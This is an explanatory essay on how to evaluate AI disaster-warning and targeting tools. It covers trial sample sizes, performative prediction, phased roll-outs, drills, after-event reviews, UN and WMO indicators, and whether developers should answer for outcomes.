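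In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 200 could not get out of a flood without help. Volunteers have time to visit 200 homes, and they choose which ones using a model that predicts how well each person would cope. The model's quality is the share of the differences in coping between people that it explains, from 0% (no better than chance) to 100%. The table uses the researchers' formula, which assumes that both the predictions and their errors follow a bell curve.

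| | Share explained | People visited | People needing help whom volunteers find (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 0% | 200 | 40 |
| Crude prediction | 5% | 200 | 59 |
| Ordinary prediction | 25% | 200 | 87 |
| Better prediction | 45% | 200 | 109 |
| Ordinary prediction, twice the visits | 25% | 400 | 138 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% | 200 | 200 |

Compared with using the ordinary prediction alone, the town finds 22 more people with the better model, or 51 more with the extra visits. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the ratio of the second gain to the first, here about 2.3, the prediction-access ratio. The town should pay for the visits unless they cost more than 2.3 times as much as the better model.

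Improving prediction helps most at the lowest and highest levels of accuracy. A crude model finds 19 more people than random choice, while 50 extra visits at random would find only 10 more. When a model is almost perfect and there are exactly enough visits for everyone in need, further improvements also help a lot. In between, where most real programmes operate, a small increase in capacity provably does more good than an equal increase in the share of variation the model explains, provided there are no more visits than people in need. But a percentage point of visits and a percentage point of accuracy are different things, so the result means little without knowing what each costs.

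Better prediction may cost less than extra visits, since software is cheap to copy. If the better model cost a quarter as much as 200 extra visits, the town should buy it. But it may be impossible to build. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues trained a model on German employment records to predict how long new jobseekers would stay out of work. It explained only 15% of the variation, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. When they simulated offering help to the 10% of jobseekers with the worst predictions, they reached 28% of those who went on to be unemployed for over a year. Offering help to 25% reached 56%. A simple set of rules that fits on one sheet of paper reached only 1% to 8% fewer people than the complex model.

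The theory counts how many people in need are found, and treats a visit to someone who didn't need it as harmless. That assumption is reasonable for a knock on the door, but it would be wrong for antibiotics or for an evacuation in which a family loses its cow. The theory also leaves out whether the visit helps, which was the open question in Wisconsin. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) extends the comparison beyond prediction and capacity to other choices planners make when designing a programme.

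### From wards to river valleys

Hospitals can test alerts this way because they see the same problem every day. SCREEN collected its 60,055 patients in under two years. Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026), in *Development to implementation to evaluation*, describe a trial at six hospitals in Georgia that runs inside the ordinary records software, which picks out eligible patients, assigns them at random and prompts the doctor. A river that floods severely six times in thirty years gives a county nothing like that number of cases. (How to measure outcomes anyway is a separate problem.)

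Nurses also train for the task, work under rules about how to respond, and learn within hours or days whether a patient got worse, so they have a chance to learn which alerts deserve attention. A county coordinator may face one deadly flood in a career, and most households will have no practice at all. They are therefore less likely than nurses to learn which alerts to trust, and anyone designing an AI tool for them should expect both over-reliance and under-reliance to be more common than hospital trials suggest.

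For the same reason, testing a tool on its own provides little evidence of how its users will perform with it. For example, the comparison of TORP's estimates with past tornado warnings could not show whether forecasters using TORP would issue better warnings. Testing that would require forecasters to work through the same storms with and without it, which they can do in a simulator.

Other differences make good predictions more valuable in a disaster than on a ward. Some patients with sepsis die even with prompt treatment, whereas almost anyone who is on high ground before a flood arrives will survive it. A false flood alarm may make a family lose a night's sleep, but it doesn't expose them to a drug's side effects. An accurate flood warning could therefore do more good than an accurate sepsis alert, even if fewer people act on it.

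Limited capacity is a bigger problem in a flood than in sepsis care. Patients with sepsis arrive a few at a time, so one outreach team can get to most of them. A flood endangers everyone in its path within the same few hours, so the town in the example can't spread its 200 visits over a month. The volunteers can't draw up a list of homes to visit while they are knocking on doors, so someone has to do it beforehand.

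The Wisconsin result suggests that a good list may not need a sophisticated model. Much of the danger to people in heatwaves and floods stays in the same places from year to year, as dropout risk does. A top-floor flat without cooling will be dangerously hot in the next heatwave too, and people who can't climb stairs will still live on the ground floor of a care home when the next flood comes. A city could find most of those addresses from housing and health records, without predicting the risk to any individual. But storms endanger different places each time, so responders still need a forecast to know which valley needs help on a given night. They can then use the list to decide whom to help first there.

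## Can outcomes be measured when disasters are rare?

Deaths are usually too rare to show whether a disaster-warning tool works, but researchers need far fewer people to learn whether a warning led more of them to leave. An agency that tested a flood-warning tool the way the SCREEN researchers tested sepsis alerts might wait five years for one severe flood, then find that too few people had died to show whether the tool helped. People who prefer accuracy scores can therefore agree that outcomes are the right thing to measure but argue that measuring them is impossible in practice. That argument is much weaker for evacuation than for deaths.

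### The size of the trial

A trial that compares two groups needs roughly this many people in each:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of the comparison group with the outcome the trial counts, such as death or evacuation, and p₂ is the same share in the group with the tool. The 7.85 comes from the usual conventions of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and a 5% chance of finding an effect when none exists.

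If a tool cuts flood deaths from 10 to 5 per 100,000 people, the sample-size formula gives about 470,000 people per group, all of them in the path of a flood. If the tool instead raises evacuation from 11% to 27%, as in the Red Crescent's study in Bangladesh, the same formula gives about 90 per group.

| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in a flood | 10 per 100,000 | 5 per 100,000 | 470,000 |
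| Evacuation, if the effect is as large as in the Red Crescent study | 11% | 27% | 90 |
| Evacuation, if the effect is as small as in the UN study | 30% | 33% | 3,800 |

When an outcome is rare and the tool halves its rate, the formula simplifies to about 47 ÷ p₁. The trial therefore needs about 47 deaths in the comparison group, whatever the death rate. At the death rate of the 2020 floods in Bangladesh, a trial of a tool that halved deaths would have needed about two million people.

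Even these numbers are too low, because they are for trials that assign people to groups one at a time. Neighbours pass warnings on to each other, so researchers usually have to assign whole villages. People in the same village tend to behave alike, so a thirtieth household there adds less information than a household in a new village. Researchers therefore multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people studied per village and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 30 households per village and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.9, so the trial of evacuation would need about 350 households in each group instead of 90, which is still easy to arrange.

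Disaster deaths cluster far more than that. Suppose that each season one village in a hundred suffers a flood that kills 10 of its 1,000 people, and that the tool cuts the deaths to 5. The average death rates are the same as before, but the trial would now need about 4.4 million people in each group, which is more than any developer will recruit for each new version of a model.

### Good predictions that look wrong

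A successful warning can also make the prediction behind it look less accurate. For example, an AI tool might list 100 households as needing rescue in a flood, 80 of which would need it if nobody warned them. Volunteers ring all 100, three quarters leave, and only 20 need rescue. Judged by the number of rescues needed, the tool was right about 20 households out of 100. A worse tool that listed only 40 households correctly would score twice as high if nobody acted on its list.

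If the developer then trains the next version on those records, it will learn that most of these households were safe and may leave them off the next list. Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020. The same problem can make a wrong prediction look right. If a tool predicts that boats can't reach a neighbourhood in time, and the crews therefore go elsewhere, people there may drown and the records will seem to confirm the prediction.

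Acting on a weather forecast usually doesn't change the hazard. A river rises to the same height whether or not people leave, though dam operators who act on a forecast can change the river's height. Evaluators can therefore usually check a hazard forecast against what happened. This is harder when AI systems predict harm to people or recommend what to do about it, because acting on their output can change the outcome.

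One way to measure accuracy when predictions change outcomes is to run the tool silently at first, recording its predictions without showing them to the people who would act on them, as the SCREEN researchers did with their alerts on every ward. For floods, somebody would have to watch the silent predictions and be ready to pass on any that showed serious danger. Another way is to compare outcomes in places that have the tool with outcomes in places that don't. If fewer people need rescue where volunteers have the list, it doesn't matter that the list looks wrong afterwards. Performative prediction is therefore a reason to run outcome trials, although people often raise it as an objection to evaluating tools in use.

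### Credit, blame and the other steps

A developer's contribution can also be hard to detect in outcomes that depend on other people's work. In the invented district of 1,000 people, a perfect forecast raised the share who had a forecast in time from 90% to 100%. By the formula, a trial would need about 70 people per group to detect that change. But the share who got out of danger rose only from 22.7% to 25.2%, and detecting that would take about 4,500 people per group. A smaller trial would probably find no effect, and the buyer might wrongly conclude that the forecast had not improved.

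Developers usually don't control the steps after a forecast, and international rules partly prevent them from doing so. At the World Meteorological Congress in October 2025, member countries endorsed new regulations on early warning services, intended to help every member provide warnings as "the single official and authoritative voice" (WMO, 2025). A company whose model feeds such a service can improve the forecast, but it can't order a national agency to send a warning.

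### Is it wrong to withhold a warning?

A trial can usually have a comparison group without taking away a warning that people would otherwise have received, and the trials in Bihar, Nepal and Bangladesh took no warning away from anyone. The ethical objection to a comparison group is that people in it could drown for the sake of the study, and researchers clearly should not withdraw a warning to create one.

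Phased trials are often defended on the grounds that an agency can't reach everyone in the first year anyway, so drawing lots for who goes first is fairer than starting with the villages nearest the main road. This argument works for volunteers, sirens and training, which are scarce, but not for a phone alert from an AI model, because sending it to another million people costs almost nothing. An evaluator who wants to study the alert itself has to find another comparison, or randomise something else, such as the wording or a follow-up call.

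The objection to randomized trials is strongest for evacuation orders. When a deadly flood looks likely, officials can't randomly decide whether to order an evacuation. When the chance is low enough that sensible officials disagree about evacuating, a trial is easier to defend because nobody knows which choice is better for the people involved.

### Measuring the steps in between

Deaths are rare, so the simplest approach is to measure the steps that must happen before a warning can prevent one. After each flood, interviewers ask a random sample of households in the affected area when they first heard a warning, from whom, what they thought it meant, and what they did and when. Researchers then calculate what share received a warning in time, what share of those understood it, and what share of those who understood it acted. These intermediate measures also show at which step the most people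 dropped out.

An average can hide poor results among the people in most danger. Suppose 70% of residents received a warning in time, including 75% of those without a disability but only 25% of the tenth who have one. A survey of 1,000 people would include about 100 disabled residents, so the estimate for them would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. Researchers who want to report results by income, age and disability therefore have to interview extra people from the smaller groups. They should also ask relatives and neighbours about anyone who died.

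Evaluators can measure some steps without a flood or a survey. *Visibility Without Guidance*, a study of public crisis communication in Lebanon (2026), scored 182 messages by how well people could act on them. UN humanitarian agencies averaged 3.10, emergency responders 2.16, and government ministries and other state bodies 1.35. Three quarters of the state messages fell in the lowest band. Only 10.4% of all messages told people whom to contact or how to get help. Developers of AI systems that draft warnings could score every draft this way before anyone sends it. The scores would not show whether anyone followed the instructions.

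*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026), which describes an AI warning tool, criticises the habit of judging warning systems by how fast and how widely they send alerts, and calls for evaluation based on outcomes. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026) goes some way towards this by covering both how Android's alerts performed in a 2025 earthquake in Turkey and how people responded to them. Phone companies are well placed to do such studies because they can tell which phones received an alert and when.

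Intermediate measures are useful only if what they measure leads to safety. During Typhoon Haiyan, many people evacuated to buildings that then flooded. They had acted correctly by the usual measure, which is whether people evacuated, so evaluators should also record where people went and whether those places stayed dry.

### Phased roll-outs

An agency that plans to give a tool to many districts can learn whether it works by introducing it in random order. The agency draws lots to decide whether each district gets the tool in the first, second or third year, and chooses in advance what to measure. After each flood, interviewers visit every flooded district, and researchers compare the districts that already have the tool with those still waiting for it.

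Evaluators can also study more disasters by combining records from many places. If a hundred counties each flood severely once every five years, they have about twenty severe floods a year in total. An AI flood model covers many rivers, so its developer has more chances to learn than any one county does. But the twenty floods are not independent tests, because one storm may cause ten of them, and if the model's forecast of that storm is wrong, it will be wrong in all ten places.

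A phased roll-out can show whether people with the tool act sooner and lose less, but usually not whether fewer die. If the agency trains local officials when it installs the software, the roll-out also won't show which of the two helped. And something else may change during the roll-out, as happened when COVID-19 arrived during SCREEN.

### Comparisons around a threshold

Where alerts go out at a fixed probability, such as 35%, researchers can compare places with forecasts just above and just below that threshold, as others did for heat alerts and for the dropout labels in Wisconsin.

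This requires the developer to store every prediction when the system makes it, including those too low to trigger anything. Officials also have to follow the line fairly strictly. If a forecaster adds an alert whenever a 34% case feels dangerous, the places with alerts will be more dangerous than those without, and the alerts will seem to do harm. Researchers can avoid this by comparing places above and below the line, whether or not an alert went out, but the effect is then harder to detect.

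This method suits an official who is deciding whether to move the threshold, because it measures what alerts near the threshold achieve. It provides little information about an alert at 90% risk, where almost nobody would argue against issuing one. There may also be few floods close enough to the threshold. Researchers can widen the band to include risks from 25% to 45%, but then the places they compare are no longer in similar danger.

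### Drills and simulators

Agencies can test parts of the warning chain on any night of the year. One easy drill, which would have been useful in Kerr County, is to call the emergency coordinator at 3 a.m. without notice and, if nobody answers, call the next person on the list. The national phone alert test of October 2023 tested the delivery step, since RAND could ask people afterwards whether they had received the message.

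Drills can also show who would be unable to act. A care home might have 24 residents on the ground floor and two night staff, who need ten minutes together to move one resident upstairs. Moving everyone would take four hours. In the 106 minutes between the first phone alert and flood stage at Hunt, they would have moved ten. An afternoon drill would reveal this problem, which forecast scores don't measure.

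Researchers can study the decision to warn in simulators. Dozens of forecasters can work through the same recorded storm, with and without the AI tool, so the rarity of disasters is much less of a problem here.

Drills take place when nobody is frightened, the roads are dry and the staff may know that a drill is coming. People who leave promptly in a drill may hesitate in a real emergency if they fear their house will be looted. Drills are therefore better at finding failures than at showing that a real evacuation would succeed. A test call can reveal that a coordinator doesn't answer the phone, but it can't show whether the coordinator would hesitate to order an evacuation.

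### Reviews after each event

After a disaster, an agency can also review what happened at each step. In August 2026 the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), WMO, the International Telecommunication Union and the Red Cross federation launched joint guidance on how to do this. According to Anticipation Hub's *Launch of the Methodological Guidance on Conducting After Event Reviews* (2026), they want countries to make such reviews routine. Reviewers examine how the authorities monitored and predicted the hazard, what forecasts and warnings they sent, and whether communication and coordination helped people respond in time. UNDRR's *After-Event Review (AER)* notes that many countries have no systematic method for these reviews. Early uses went well, but UNDRR reports that feedback showed a need for structured training.

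A post-disaster review can examine every death, as Rhein and Kreibich did in the Ahr valley, so it works even when there are too few deaths for statistics. For each victim, reviewers can ask whether and when a warning arrived and what stopped the person from leaving. But a review has no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened with a different tool.

A common template would let researchers compare events across countries. WMO's *Adding Value in the Early Warnings Value Chain* offers a framework of this kind for forecasters, emergency managers and government inquiry teams. But the template would mislead if agencies used it only after disasters. Suppose officials had hesitated in 8 of 10 floods that killed people and in 30 of 40 similar floods that killed nobody. The rates would be 80% and 75%, so hesitation would explain very little about why some floods were deadly. Agencies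 should therefore review every flood above a certain size, including the ones that ended well.

The guidance emphasises learning over blame. That makes officials more willing to admit, for example, that they were asleep, but it may not satisfy bereaved families. Inquiries like those in Koblenz and Catarroja have to establish who was at fault, so witnesses have good reason to say as little as possible. A country probably needs both a learning review and a fault inquiry, with separate staff and rules about what the learning review can pass on.

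### What the UN and WMO count

Celeste Saulo, WMO's Secretary-General, has written that the success of Early Warnings for All is measured "in lives saved and livelihoods protected" (quoted in Health Policy Watch, *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems*). The official indicators mostly do not measure these outcomes. Governments report these indicators voluntarily under the Sendai Framework, a 2015 UN agreement on reducing disaster losses. WMO's *Toolkit for Monitoring & Evaluation of Early Warnings for All* (2024) lists the six that concern warnings.

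| Indicator | What it counts |
|---|---|
| G-1 | Countries with a multi-hazard warning system (combines G-2 to G-5) |
| G-2 | Countries that monitor and forecast several hazards |
| G-3 | People per 100,000 whom warnings cover |
| G-4 | Share of local governments with a plan to act on warnings |
| G-5 | Countries with usable information about disaster risk |
| G-6 | Share of people at risk whom an evacuation protected in advance, after a warning |

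Only G-6 describes what happened to people. In July 2025 Kerr County had phone alerts and a written plan, so it would have counted as a success under G-4 and probably under G-3.

The toolkit also has a longer list of items that countries and projects can choose from, and some are good intermediate measures. They include whether people in hard-to-reach communities say they received timely, understandable warnings that enabled them to act, whether a country tracks how well people understand and trust its alerts, and how many warnings led to early action.

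The latest global figures, published in November 2026, still mostly measure coverage. Seventeen more countries reported having a multi-hazard system than in March 2025. Global Issues also reports that agencies took anticipatory action 146 times in 54 countries in 2025 and reached 9.6 million people. "Reached" means that people received help, and the trials in Bangladesh show that the benefits of that help can be real but small. WMO and UNDRR are leading trials of a maturity index that would rate each country's capacity to warn. This would be more informative than recording whether a country has a system, but it would still not measure outcomes.

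CREWS is an international fund for warning systems in the poorest countries and small island states. In the draft of its plan for 2026 to 2030, which its steering committee has since approved, CREWS (2026) states that where data come from outside monitoring systems, it can't establish how much of a change its projects caused. It intends to add measures of trust and behaviour as methods and data improve. The plan also includes $35 million for new technologies, and CREWS justifies AI forecasting by its lower cost, longer lead times and greater accuracy.

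WMO's work on AI also began with forecasts. WMO reports that its Executive Council set up an advisory group on AI in 2025 and planned technical guidelines for AI prediction and a pilot study of river flood forecasts. In a separate project, countries around the western Pacific compared the tropical cyclone tracks predicted by AI models with the actual tracks. According to Bouchet's slides on the project, the AI models generally did better than traditional ones. Checking forecast accuracy first is sensible, because a weather service shouldn't use a model that predicts cyclone tracks poorly.

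WMO's new regulations for warning services go further along the chain, covering the design, operation and continuous improvement of national services. WMO formally notified its members of the regulations in July 2026 (*Endorsement of Early Warning Services Technical Regulations by the World Meteorological Congress*, 2026). In the same month, UNDRR (2026) publicised a UN report on using AI at every stage of the chain, which stresses that AI can't solve the problem alone. So far, the emphasis is on testing AI models for accuracy and expecting governments to evaluate everything after the forecast.

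### Should developers answer for outcomes?

The first argument against holding developers responsible for outcomes is that they can't make a coordinator pick up the phone or give a family a car. Holding them responsible might also excuse the people who could have done these things. Andrew Tupper, WMO's head of early warning services, puts some of the responsibility on users. In PINA's *‘Don’t switch your brain off’* (2026), a report from a meeting of Pacific weather services, he argues that people have a duty to think about the information they get, because AI can give a wrong answer confidently when its data are poor.

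Judging developers by outcomes could also discourage them from serving the people who most need help. In the invented district, the perfect forecast got 25 more people out of danger. Suppose a poorer district differs only in that 20% of those who believe the warning can act on it, instead of 60%. The same forecast would raise the number who get out of danger there from 76 to 84. A company paid for each extra person protected would earn three times as much in the richer district. Only the proportional gain, 11% in both districts, reflects what the company contributed.

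Legal liability might distort warnings too. If a company could be sued for missed floods but not for false alarms, it would set its warning thresholds very low. If it could be sued for both, it might word its warnings too vaguely to be held to them.

The argument for requiring developers to measure outcomes is that they control more than the forecast. They choose the default threshold, the wording, the languages and who receives the output. Tupper expects AI to translate cyclone warnings and to combine hazard forecasts with data on where vulnerable people live. A company whose product does those things is partly responsible for whether warnings reach people and are understood. It also has the records, and often the money, to find out whether its tool helped. If nobody requires it to find out, it will probably keep publishing accuracy scores, which cost less to produce and make the tool look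 better.

Much of this disagreement goes away if each company is responsible for the steps its product covers. A company that sells only river forecasts should answer for their accuracy and calibration, and perhaps for decision calibration if it recommends a threshold. A company that sends alerts to phones should also have to show that they arrive in time and that people understand them. A company whose system recommends which streets to evacuate should have to show, first in simulators and then in a phased roll-out, that officials who use it make better decisions than officials who don't.

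Developers should not have to guarantee a low death toll, but an agency buying a system can require them by contract to help find out what happened. The developer would store every prediction with an independent body, hand over its delivery records after each event, and pay a fixed share of the cost of surveying the people in the hazard's path. It would owe that share whether or not the hazard proved serious, so it would gain nothing if nobody investigated.
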